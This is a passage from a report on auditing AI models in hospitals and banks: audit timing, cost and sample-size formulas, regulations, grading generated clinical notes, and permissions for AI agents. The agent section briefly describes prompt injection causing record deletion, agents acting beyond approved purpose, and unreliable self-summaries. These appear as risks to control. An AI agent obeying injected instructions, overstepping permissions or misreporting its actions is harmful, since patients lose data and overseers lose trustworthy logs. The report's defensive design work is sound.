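Employees from outside the department that uses the model can carry out an internal audit. They know the organisation's systems and can start quickly, but they answer to the same senior management as the people they audit. An outside firm, or perhaps specialists from another hospital, can carry out an external audit. These auditors have less to fear from the clinical director but need time to understand the local data. The FDIC advises banks that hire outsiders to agree a written scope of work with them and to have someone on staff who can understand and evaluate the results.

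Either kind of auditor can also carry out an event-triggered audit after a change or an incident. It can be much smaller than a scheduled audit because it only has to examine what the event could have affected.

The FDIC says that validation should generally be done by people who are not responsible for developing or using the model and have no stake in whether it is found valid. This is a sensible standard for auditors too. The FDIC also says that banks should judge independence by actions and outcomes. If reviewers have criticised models for years and no model has ever changed, they probably lack influence. Internal auditors who have carried out validation work should not assess the overall framework, according to the FDIC, because they would be assessing their own work.

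An outside firm may want next year's contract, so it can lose its independence as easily as an employee can. Someone other than the decision owner should therefore choose the auditor. In the invented hospital, the chief medical officer and the board should receive the report at the same time as the clinical director. If an auditor helps design a repair, someone else should check whether it worked.

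### What the rules say about timing

The idea that a model needs a yearly check comes largely from US bank supervision. The 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7, told banks to review each model at least annually, and more often if warranted. This review was meant to establish whether the model was working as intended and whether the existing validation was sufficient. It was not an audit, and it could simply confirm earlier work. The guidance called it good practice to repeat the full validation "at some fixed interval" but didn't specify an interval for that or for internal audits.

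The Federal Reserve and the other agencies replaced that guidance in April 2026 with SR 26-2, which drops the annual minimum. The timing of validation now depends on the model's purpose and method, how often and how much it changes, and what data are available. The frequency of monitoring reports depends partly on materiality, meaning how much the bank's decisions rely on the model and how important its purpose is. A bank may only need to keep an immaterial model on a list, monitor it and watch for conditions that would make it material. The new text covers internal audit only for banks that already include it in their model risk management.

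New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the previous year. The audit compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes and ethnic groups. It need not examine whether the tool predicts job performance or whether anyone responds to complaints, so an employer could comply and still know little about how well its controls work.

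Illinois has chosen the same interval for certain large developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The National Law Review's *Colorado's Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026) reports that a law signed in July requires them to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. A hospital or bank that uses one of their models would still have to arrange its own audit.

The US federal government leaves the timing of audits largely to its agencies. Memorandum M-25-21 from the White House budget office (OMB), dated 3 April 2025 in the AGORA database of AI policies (*Memo 25-21*, 2025), covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must assess the impact of such a system before using it, and someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review the assessment. After launch, agencies must reassess the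 system periodically and, where feasible, have people review it for adverse effects. OMB doesn't specify how often to do either, but it does require an agency's chief AI officer to recertify every waiver from these rules each year.

OMB also requires agencies to plan to reassess AI after a significant modification. This includes changes in the context of use that alter the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. For example, if a hospital began using its sepsis scores to allocate intensive-care beds, that could count as a significant modification even if the software stayed the same.

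Colorado has moved away from a fixed interval. Its 2024 AI act would have required deployers to complete annual impact assessments, but it never took effect. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) confirms that the governor signed its replacement on 14 May 2026. According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), the new act omits the annual assessment and risk-management programme requirements.

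From 1 January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires Colorado deployers to tell people when an automated tool materially influences certain important decisions about them, and to explain adverse outcomes within 30 days. People who receive an adverse outcome can ask to correct their data and to have a person review the decision, as far as is commercially reasonable. Developers must also notify deployers of material updates within a reasonable time. Such a notice is a good reason for a deployer to hold an event-triggered audit, although the act doesn't link the two.

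It is unclear when enforcement of the new act will begin. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), dated 27 November, reports that the state had adopted detailed regulations that were not yet final. The AI company xAI is challenging the act in federal court and had 28 days from the adoption of the regulations to request an injunction. The state's attorney general can't enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on that request. Many hospitals are probably unaffected, because organisations covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law, are generally exempt, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026).

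### A fixed interval or a risk-based one?

The best argument for auditing at fixed intervals is that a manager who expects a bad result can't postpone the audit by claiming that nothing has changed. Scheduled audits can also reveal faults that nobody foresaw, because they don't need a particular event to trigger them. Fixed intervals also make results easier to compare. Sepsis rates, for example, can vary with the seasons, so a January audit is most informative when compared with the previous January's.

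But a yearly interval is unrelated to how fast models fail. Two of the four systems that Kopanitsa followed had clearly lost calibration within six months, so a first audit after a year would have been late. A uniform interval also means auditing a model that forecasts bed demand as often as one that decides who gets an alert.

Setting the audit interval by risk avoids this waste, but it depends on someone rating the risk honestly. The people who know the model best are often the ones whose work would be audited. If they rate the risk too low, the model gets fewer audits, and nobody is likely to discover the mistake.

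It seems best to combine the two by setting a maximum interval for each risk tier. Anyone responsible for the model should be able to move an audit to an earlier date, but only someone outside the department, such as a board committee, should be able to delay one.

A predictable date also lets staff tidy up just before the auditor arrives. The organisation can avoid this by choosing a random date within each period. With audits on the same date every quarter, a fault that starts at a random time lasts an average of 6.5 weeks before the next audit. With a random date in each quarter, the average rises only to about 7.6 weeks. Completely random audits that average four a year would raise it to 13 weeks, which is a long delay to accept just to make audits harder to predict.

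### What the costs imply

A simple calculation gives a first estimate of the interval. Let *c* be the cost of an audit and *T* the number of years between audits. Let *r* be the number of faults a year that only an audit would reveal, and *h* the harm that one of these faults does per year while it lasts. A fault lasts *T*/2 years on average before the next audit, so the total cost per year is

*c*/*T* + *rhT*/2

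Less frequent audits reduce the first term but increase the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

*T* = √(2*c*/(*rh*))

Suppose an audit costs $20,000, such a fault occurs once every two years (*r* = 0.5), and it does $1,000,000 of harm a year. Then *T* is 0.28 years, or about 3.4 months.

| Interval | Audits per year | Cost of audits | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
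| One month | 12 | $240,000 | $21,000 | $261,000 |
| Three months | 4 | $80,000 | $62,500 | $142,500 |
| Six months | 2 | $40,000 | $125,000 | $165,000 |
| One year | 1 | $20,000 | $250,000 | $270,000 |

The interval does not need to be exact. Quarterly audits cost less than 1% more than the theoretical best interval, and six-monthly audits cost about 17% more. The square root in the formula also reduces the effect of bad guesses. If the true harm is a quarter of what the hospital assumed, the best interval only doubles, to 6.8 months.

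The formula should count only harm from faults that monitoring misses, such as an unapproved use of the scores. It should leave out a fall in the model's sensitivity from 80% to 70%, because that would almost certainly set off a monthly alarm. If the hospital did count such a fall, $1,000,000 would be far too low a figure for the harm. The model would miss 600 more sepsis cases a year, so each would be valued at less than $1,700, though sepsis can kill. Because the formula leaves out faults that monitoring catches, better monitoring lengthens the interval between audits. If it caught four out of five of the faults that now need an audit, *r* would fall to 0.1 and *T* would rise to 7.6 months.

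The formula also counts harm to patients as the hospital's own loss. A hospital that counted only the losses it bears itself, say a tenth of the total, would calculate an interval of nearly 11 months. This is a good reason for a regulator, or at least the board, to set the maximum interval.

The formula also assumes that faults are equally likely at any time, but many follow an update or a change in how people use the model. If the hospital audits those changes when they happen, the scheduled audits only have to find the remaining faults. When half of all faults follow such changes, the interval between scheduled audits rises to 4.8 months.

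It also assumes that an audit finds every fault and that staff repair it immediately. If each audit has only a chance *d* of finding a given fault, the fault lasts for *T*(1/*d* − 1/2) years on average, and the best interval becomes

*T* = √(*c*/(*rh*(1/*d* − 1/2)))

An audit that finds half of the faults should take place about every two months, at a total cost of about $245,000 a year. An audit that costs twice as much but finds all of them should take place every 4.8 months, at a total cost of $200,000 a year, so a thorough audit can be better value than a frequent one. The case for thoroughness is even stronger in practice, because this calculation assumes that each audit has an independent chance of finding a fault. Auditors who never look at the access log will miss an unapproved use every time.

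Some faults also start small. If a fault does no harm at first but gets steadily worse, reaching a rate of $1,000,000 a year after 12 months, the best audit interval is about six months. For a fault that could kill someone soon after it starts, the hospital should base the interval on the longest time it would accept the fault going unnoticed, rather than on average cost. A fault that starts just after an audit can last for the whole interval, which is twice the average time.

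### How many cases an audit needs

The cost formula can suggest an interval in which too few patients fall ill for the auditor to learn anything about the model's accuracy. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether sensitivity has fallen from *p*₀ to *p*₁. The number of patients with sepsis needed is roughly

*n* = ((1.645 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))/(*p*₀ − *p*₁))²

The two constants give a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. To detect a fall from 80% to 70%, the auditor needs about 109 patients with sepsis. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% takes about 418. The table shows how long the hypothetical hospital would take to see that many patients with sepsis.

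| Patients | Sepsis cases per month | Fall to 70% | Fall to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital | 500 | 1 week | 25 days |
| Group with 10% of cases | 50 | 2 months | 8 months |
| Group with 1% of cases | 5 | 22 months | 7 years |

These times assume that the hospital finds every case the model missed, so a real audit would often need longer.

For the smallest group, a quarterly audit would have 15 cases. To keep false alarms below 5%, the auditor could raise a concern only if the model had missed at least seven of them. If sensitivity in the group had fallen to 70%, the auditor would detect the fall only 13% of the time. Monthly audits wouldn't help, since each would have even fewer new cases. A quarterly report of "no significant difference" for this group therefore gives almost no reassurance, and the auditor should state how large a fall in sensitivity the audit could have detected.

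More frequent audits also don't make outcomes available any sooner. If a bank's model predicts whether borrowers will default within two years, full results exist only for loans that are at least two years old.

By contrast, auditors can detect many control failures from very few cases. One log entry can prove that somebody changed the threshold without approval. Auditors can therefore check controls often, but before auditing outcomes for a small group, they should wait until there are enough cases or find more elsewhere.

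The simplest way to get more cases is to combine several periods, but the hospital must then keep its records long enough. If it kept logs only for the EU AI Act's six-month minimum, it would have only 30 cases from the smallest group. Colorado's new act requires deployers to keep records for three years, but only those needed to show compliance, which may not include every score and input. Results from different versions of the model should stay separate, so frequent updates can prevent a small group from ever accumulating enough cases.

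Hospitals can also pool their data. Ten similar hospitals using the same version of the model could collect 109 cases from the smallest group in about two months. They would have to agree on a definition of sepsis and allow for their different thresholds. Pooled results can reveal a weakness in the model itself, but they can hide a fault in one hospital's data feed. Statistical methods that estimate a small group's results partly from those of larger groups have a similar drawback. They assume the groups are fairly alike, so if the model works unusually badly for the small group, the estimate will look too good.

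Targeted sampling helps if too few records are being reviewed. Suppose the smallest group also makes up 1% of the hospital's patients, or 100 a month. Reading all their records at ten minutes each would take about 17 hours a month and should find most of the cases the model missed. A random sample of the whole hospital would include very few of these patients. But if only five of them fall ill each month, reading more records can't find more than five cases a month.

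Old records can partly fill that gap. If the hospital has five years of them, the validator can run the current model version on about 300 sepsis cases from the group, enough to detect sensitivity about six percentage points below the expected 80%. Because this test uses past data, it can't show whether today's data feed is broken or whether nurses ignore alerts for some patients.

The auditor can also look for causes of unequal performance that can be detected without a diagnosis, such as missing blood results. Detecting a rise in missing results from 10% to 20% takes about 69 patients, or three weeks' worth from the smallest group. A rise doesn't prove that the model has become less accurate for these patients, but the hospital can work on fixing the problem while it waits for better evidence.

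### A schedule and its triggers

The schedule below is a proposal based on the calculations above and on judgement. It is not an established standard, and no trial appears to have compared different audit intervals. The intervals for independent audits are maximums.

| Risk tier | Example | Monitoring | Decision owner's review | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Sepsis alert | Data feed daily; alerts weekly; accuracy monthly | Monthly | Controls every three months; full external audit every year |
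| Medium | Choosing which patients to remind about appointments | Data feed weekly; accuracy every three months | Every three months | Full internal audit every year |
| Low | Forecasting demand for beds | Every three months | Every year | Check every two years that the use is still low-risk |

For the high tier, a controls audit checks the live version and threshold, the access log, the overrides and the response to alarms. The first should take place within three months of launch, when staff are still forming habits and differences between test data and live data first show up. If four audits in a row find nothing serious, the board could extend the interval to six months, which, judging by the cost table, would not be very expensive.

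The full audit also recalculates the metrics, examines the validation and assesses results for each group, using as many months of data as needed. If the audit costs $100,000 and every five years finds one otherwise hidden fault that does $1,000,000 of harm a year, the formula gives an interval of one year. Real costs will differ, so a hospital should use its own figures.

The following events should trigger an audit without waiting for the next scheduled date:

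- The provider releases a new version, changes a component or reports a fault at another customer.
- Someone changes the threshold, recalibrates the model or alters the meaning of an input.
- Staff start to use the scores for a new purpose, at a new site or for a new group of patients.
- An alarm has no explanation after the initial investigation, or the same alarm keeps returning.
- A person suffers serious harm in a case where the model may have contributed.
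- Several complaints or appeals succeed for the same reason.
- The rate of overrides changes sharply, or overrides consistently improve on the model. The FDIC regards the latter as often a sign that the model needs revision.
- A new decision owner takes over, or the hospital wants to restart the model after a suspension.

An audit triggered by a planned change should take place before the change goes live where possible. For audits triggered by something that has already happened, the hospital could set a deadline of 30 days, or a few days if patients may still be at risk. The provider shouldn't be the only judge of whether an update is important enough to trigger an audit. Colorado's definition of a material update excludes bug fixes that don't materially affect the model's outputs or performance for its intended use, but a fix that is harmless for most customers might still matter to a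 hospital with an unusual data feed.

A triggered audit should not postpone the next scheduled one. If it did, a department could put off its full audit indefinitely by making small changes and having someone check only those.

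## What changes when the model writes text or takes actions?

The sepsis model returns a score, and within about two weeks the hospital usually knows whether the patient had sepsis. Generative AI produces new text instead. Suppose the hospital in this example buys a generative tool to draft the note for each emergency patient's record. The tool works from a recording of the consultation and the patient's earlier records, and the treating doctor edits and signs the draft.

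The hospital can't measure sensitivity or calibration for a draft note, because the note has no score or alert to compare with an outcome. A note might contain 20 statements, of which 19 are correct and one is dangerous. The hospital also can't simply compare the draft with a reference note, because two good notes about the same patient might have almost no sentences in common.

The same recording can also produce a different draft each time, because these systems usually select words partly at random. A case that passes a test once may therefore fail when the test is repeated.

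Many of these tools run on the provider's servers, so the provider may change the model without the hospital installing anything. Some organisations may not know they have such a tool. PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* warns that a vendor may have added AI to a product in a routine update, and that US state examiners may ask financial companies for records of recent platform changes.

The model that drafts notes could also translate discharge instructions or summarise records for the bed manager, but a good result on one task is weak evidence that it will do well on the others. The hospital should therefore approve and register each use separately, with a testable purpose such as "drafts notes in English on adult patients for a doctor to sign" rather than "supports documentation".

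### What bank supervisors have published

The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies excluded generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in other systems, from their April guidance on model risk because both are new and changing quickly. Banks still need controls for these tools, but the guidance leaves each bank's risk management to decide which ones.

In April 2026 the OCC said that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management, and in particular on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The request would only gather comments, and as of the end of November the agencies do not appear to have published it. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, the FDIC has issued a separate request about its IT examinations. In it, the FDIC mentions agentic AI and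 asks how examiners can distinguish unsafe adoption from properly controlled experiments.

The OCC, acting alone, announced a framework for its examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026), dated 4 November. The title is the US government's current term for AI. In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however simple the technology. For example, a rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Classifying systems this way would also catch a scheme like Robodebt.

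The OCC's framework includes four illustrative risk tiers. The lowest is for tools that people fully control and that don't expose sensitive data, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. Even though a doctor signs every note, the hospital's note tool would not qualify for this tier because it handles health records.

### Measuring the quality of a draft

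For generated text, the hospital needs people to grade a random sample of drafts against the recordings and records. Two rates matter most:

unsupported rate = statements with no basis in the sources ÷ all statements in the drafts

omission rate = important facts missing from the drafts ÷ all important facts in the sources

Neither the unsupported rate nor the omission rate is enough alone. A draft of one true sentence has an unsupported rate of zero even if it leaves out most of the important facts, and the omission rate won't catch an invented penicillin allergy in a draft that repeats everything in the source. When measuring omissions, graders should list the important facts before they read the draft, because the draft may influence what they consider important.

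The hospital also has to count how many notes contain unsupported statements. Suppose 300 notes contain 6,000 statements, and 60 of those statements (1%) are unsupported. If each one is in a different note, 20% of notes are affected. If all 60 come from six bad recordings, 2% of notes are affected, and the hospital should check the microphones first.

Errors also differ in seriousness. A wrong date for a childhood operation is a nuisance, but a missing allergy could kill someone. Before grading starts, the clinical director should define a serious error, for example as one that could change treatment if unnoticed. Two clinicians should independently grade some of the same notes to check whether they agree on what is serious. If they often disagree, a change in the monthly rate may only reflect who did the grading.

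If the tool searches the patient's records for relevant passages before it writes, the hospital should measure the search separately, because faults in the search and faults in the writing need different repairs. Naveed and colleagues, in their review of monitoring in live systems, point out that without a separate measurement nobody can tell which of the two caused a poor answer.

The share of drafts that doctors accept unedited is available immediately, without extra work. But like the override rate, it can be the same whether the drafts are excellent or doctors are signing without reading. The graded sample can help show which is happening. For example, if 30 of the 300 drafts contained an error that mattered and doctors signed 18 of those unedited, they corrected at most 12 of the 30, or 40%. If the unedited share rises while that percentage falls, the doctors are probably relying on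 the tool too much.

Naveed and colleagues found that the evidence on monitoring was especially weak for generative AI and came mostly from vendors and other non-academic sources. A vendor's error rates for a note-writing tool therefore need a local check, as the sepsis model's figures did, because accents and background noise may differ from those in the vendor's tests.

### Re-running a fixed set of cases

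A fixed test set lets the hospital compare versions of the tool. The hospital could keep 200 old consultations, with the patients' details removed and the important facts already agreed, and run the tool on them whenever the version changes. A change to the hospital's instructions to the model, or to the documents the model can search, also counts as a new version. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that a single validation may not be enough if outputs vary or if updates, prompts or third parties can change how the system behaves.

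The provider may not announce every change, so the hospital should also run a smaller set every week. An unexpected shift in the results is a reason to ask the provider what changed, and to start the change control described earlier if the answer is unsatisfactory.

Each case needs several runs. If the tool makes a serious error on a case one time in five, a single run will miss the fault 80% of the time, and five runs will miss it 33% of the time. But five runs of 200 cases are less informative than 1,000 different cases, because they cover only 200 patients.

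The set of cases will also become outdated as illnesses, staff and forms change. The hospital should add recent cases every few months and report them separately at first, so that results on the older cases can still be compared over time. It should keep the whole set from the provider, who might otherwise tune the tool to it.

### What 300 clean notes prove

Suppose clinicians grade 300 randomly chosen notes and find no serious error. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time satisfies

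(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. This is the 95% upper bound. A quick approximation is 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of notes.

At 10,000 notes a month, a 1% rate means 100 notes with a serious error. The real number may be far lower, but the sample can't show that.

| Notes graded, none with a serious error | 95% upper bound | Possible serious errors a month | Grading time at ten minutes a note |
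|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 | 5 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 500 hours |

The first row also applies to small groups within the sample. If 30 of the 300 patients spoke through an interpreter, the hospital knows only that the rate of serious errors for these patients is probably below 9.5%.

The calculation assumes that graders find every serious error. If they find only 80%, the upper bound for 300 notes rises to about 1.2%. The calculation also assumes that all 300 notes come from the same version of the tool.

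Average quality is a poor guide to such rare errors. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the OCC wants monitoring that can address both average performance and rare events that could do material harm. For the hospital, this means reading more of the notes in which an error would be most dangerous, such as those that change a dose, and keeping that sample separate from the random one.

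### Can another model do the grading?

A second model can grade all 10,000 notes in a month, which would be impractical for a team of clinicians. But its verdicts are also generated text and can be wrong, so the hospital has to test it against clinicians' verdicts first.

Suppose the grading model flags 80% of the notes that contain a serious error and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If 100 of the 10,000 notes contain a serious error, the model flags 80 of those and 495 of the others, for a total of 575. Counting every flag as a serious error would give an error rate of 5.75%, nearly six times the true rate of 1%.

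The hospital can correct for this. If *g* is the share of notes flagged, *s* the share of bad notes that the grader catches and *f* the share of sound notes that it wrongly flags, then

true rate = (*g* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

Here that gives (0.0575 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 1%. But this estimate is very sensitive to small errors in *f*. If *f* were 4% instead of 5%, the same flags would imply a true rate of 2.3%. Clinicians would need to grade thousands of sound notes to measure *f* precisely enough, and that would defeat the purpose.

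A grading model is much more useful for choosing which notes clinicians should read. Reading the 575 flagged notes takes about 96 hours and finds 80 serious errors. Clinicians would have to read about 8,000 randomly chosen notes to find as many. They still need to read a small random sample of unflagged notes, because the grader misses 20 bad notes a month and may always miss the same kind.

That risk is greater if the grader and the drafting tool use the same underlying model, since both may then miss the same plausible mistake. A grader given only the finished draft cannot find omissions. The hospital should record the grader's version and test it again after each update, because a change in the grader could otherwise look like a change in the notes.

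### Who owns a step that nobody approved?

An AI agent carries out a task by taking a series of steps in other systems, often choosing each step after seeing the result of the last. An agent that arranges follow-up care for the hospital, for example, might read the emergency record, book appointments and order repeat blood tests.

An agent that takes ten steps for each of 10,000 patients a month takes 100,000 steps. Approving every step would take 833 hours at 30 seconds each, and automation bias would make such hurried approvals a weak safeguard. So nobody approves most steps. But somebody gave the agent permission to take each kind of step, and responsibility can be tied to that permission. Each permission needs a named owner who sets its limits and can withdraw it.

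| Permission | Owner | Limit | Approval of each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read emergency records | Head of clinical informatics | Patients discharged in the past 14 days | None |
| Book an appointment | Manager of the clinic concerned | Slots that the clinic has released | None |
| Order a repeat blood test | Clinical director | Listed tests, once per patient | None |
| Cancel an existing appointment | Manager of the clinic concerned | One per patient | Clinic staff |
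| Change a prescription | Clinical director | Listed medicines | Treating doctor |
| Delete or merge records | Nobody | Access blocked | Not allowed |

*Agentic Accountability* proposes a similar scheme that sorts actions into four tiers, from full automation to prohibition, according to their stakes and whether anyone can reverse them. This lets staff spend their time on the actions that matter most. If 2% of the agent's 100,000 monthly steps are hard to undo, staff have 2,000 to approve. At two minutes each, which is long enough to look at the patient's record, that takes about 67 hours a month.

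Someone still has to answer for the agent as a whole, because permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. An agent allowed to read any record and send email outside the hospital can leak every record. The clinical director should therefore remain the decision owner, as in the earlier role table, and approve each new combination of permissions.

The limits should be technical wherever possible. An agent told not to delete records may still delete them, especially if someone hides a contrary instruction in a document it reads (an attack called prompt injection). If the agent's account lacks permission to delete records, the attack cannot make it delete them.

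A limit on steps per hour also helps. The hospital's agent normally takes about 140 steps an hour. If a fault made it repeat steps at a rate of 5,000 an hour and staff needed half an hour to stop it, it would take 2,500 steps in that time. A cap of 300 an hour would reduce that to 150.

Small error rates add up over a long task. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, all ten steps are right for about 90% of patients, which leaves roughly 960 patients a month with at least one wrong step. Checking only the end result would miss some of these errors because, as Naveed and colleagues observe, a correct final answer can hide needless steps, invalid requests or an unsafe action. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), OCC examiners may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even if the result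 looks reasonable. That is sensible, since similar overstepping could cause harm in another case.

The hospital needs a complete action log to find such steps. Each entry should record the time, the agent's version, the permission it used, the action it requested from the other system, the result, and who approved the step, if anyone. The booking and laboratory systems should write these entries, because an agent's own summary of its work is generated text and may be wrong.

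The hospital also needs a way to stop the agent, and has to test it. Switching off the screen where staff give it tasks may leave queued steps running, so the procedure should cut off the agent's access to other systems. The test should list half-completed tasks and measure how long the last step takes to finish. If the agent has cancelled an appointment but not booked its replacement, a person has to book it that day.

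OpenAI reported in July 2026 that it had paused internal use of one of its own long-running models after incidents, then later restored limited access with monitoring. Because this is the developer's own account, it is weak evidence that the new monitoring was adequate. But OpenAI could watch the model more closely than any customer could and still had to pause it, so a deployer should expect to need its own stop procedure at some point.

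Some agents that act in an organisation's systems belong to someone else. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned in November that a bank may be unable to confirm whether a customer has authorised an agent trying to act in their account (CNA, *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*). The bank can't assign an owner for such an agent, but it can decide which actions in its systems always need the customer's confirmation.

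### Is existing governance enough?

Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners can use their existing tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. The agencies have largely taken this approach. In June, sources told Reuters that supervisors were relying on existing frameworks for models, vendors and consumer protection instead of writing AI rules, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October, supervisors were asking how banks limit, approve and log what agents do, and how banks would shut the agents down, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports.

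There are good reasons for this view. Most of the controls in this section are adapted from older ones: a named owner, a stated purpose, tests before and after a change, a log and a fallback process. Detailed rules could also become outdated quickly, and the OCC expects to update its framework regularly.

The opposing view is that "existing governance" leaves too much undecided. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI themselves. The OCC's framework answers some questions, but it isn't binding. It mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

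An authority that relies on another's guidance can repeat its gaps. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has drafted sound practices that refer institutions to the April guidance. In a submission to the Board, XSOC Corp objects that this guidance excludes the systems supervisors worry about most. The guidance does exclude those systems, although the company promotes its own technical controls and so has an interest in finding gaps.

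The first view seems right for controls inside the organisation. A hospital or bank can name an owner for each permission or read 300 notes without a new law. The case for new rules is stronger where the deployer depends on someone else. A small clinic can't make a large provider accept the contract terms described earlier, such as notice of every model change, however good its internal governance is.

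US bank regulators have proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on vendors and other third parties with a less prescriptive version, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*. They found that banks had applied the old guidance too uniformly, and they say that failing to follow the new version would not by itself lead to supervisory action. The change may spare banks pointless checks on low-risk suppliers, but it would leave it to them to require notice of model changes in their contracts.

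## Do organisations carry out these checks, and do the checks prevent harm?

Most US hospitals that use predictive models say they test at least some of them on their own patients, but far fewer test most of their models for bias. In hiring, outsiders can rarely tell whether employers have done the audits New York City requires. No published trial appears to have tested whether a governance checklist for models reduces harm, so the closest evidence comes from surgery.

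### What US hospitals report

Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed US hospitals' 2023 answers to the American Hospital Association's annual information technology survey in *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals*. MedTech Dive reports that about 65% of hospitals used AI or predictive models built into their record systems. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen report in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that 61% of those hospitals had tested the models' accuracy on their own data, but only 44% had tested for bias.

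These percentages probably refer to hospitals that tested most or all of their models. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, found in the same survey that 63% had tested most or all of their models for accuracy and 80% had tested at least some. The table gives ONC's figures as shares of the hospitals that used such models.

| Check | Most or all models, 2023 | Most or all models, 2024 | At least some models, 2024 |
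|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 82% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 74% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | Not asked | 58% | 79% |

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports lower figures for 2024. Of its 1,752 hospitals, 66% had tested most or all of their models for accuracy, 53% had tested them for bias, and 53% monitored them after launch. Some of these hospitals use models outside the record system, which may partly explain the lower figures. About 47% did all three for most or all of their models, and 33% did none of the three on that scale, though some of those may have checked one or two models.

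Hospitals reported all these figures themselves, and about half of the hospitals did not reply in 2024. The answers were weighted by hospital size, ownership and similar traits, but hospitals with good governance may still have been more willing to respond. The answers also don't show how thorough a test was or whether anyone acted on the result.

The survey went to each hospital's chief executive, with a request to pass it to whoever knew most about the hospital's health IT. In 2024, 15% of the hospitals using models still didn't know whether anyone had tested them for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether anyone had tested them for bias. Asked who was accountable for evaluating the models, 74% of hospitals named more than one person or group, and a quarter named four. ONC compares this to the layers of control in a bank, but it may also mean that each group expects another to do the work.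 The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

The amount of AI that hospitals need to check is growing quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in the 2025 survey, up from 32% a year earlier. Part of that rise comes from a wider survey question, because the 2024 figure covered only tools built into the record system. The comparable figure for 2025 is 61%, still almost double. Hospitals that used AI reported an average of nine different uses. The paper gives no figures on local testing, so it can't show whether testing has kept up.

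Early adoption of generative AI did not rise or fall steadily with the number of checks hospitals did. In 2024, 40% of the hospitals that did all three checks on most or all of their predictive models already used generative AI, compared with 61% of those that did only one and 28% of those that did none.

### What outsiders can see of New York's hiring audits

Researchers can check compliance with Local Law 144 without relying on self-reports, because employers have to publish a summary of each yearly bias audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and looked for the required documents from 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices about the use of a tool from 13 (3%).

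The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer needs an audit only if it relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two employers buy the same software, only one might need an audit, because the requirement depends on how their recruiters use the score, which outsiders can't see.

An employer without a visible audit might have no such tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, might have posted the audit somewhere hard to find, or might never have heard of the law. Only some of these are breaches. *Null Compliance* calls this situation "null compliance", in which researchers can count the employers that visibly comply but not the ones that don't.

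Employers also have a reason not to publish a bad result. A fine of $1,500 a day adds up to at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more. The published audits may therefore overrepresent good results. They report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.8. US regulators usually suspect discrimination when the ratio is below 0.8. About 96% of the ratios in the students' sample were above that level.

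Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours over 18 months on a wider search. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, and about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit they could find. Some employers or auditors had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the researchers had to save copies to keep the earlier results. Many reports also lacked demographic data for some applicants, which can change the result. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9. If another 40 applicants did not state their sex, but all were women and five of them advanced, the true ratio would be about 0.71.

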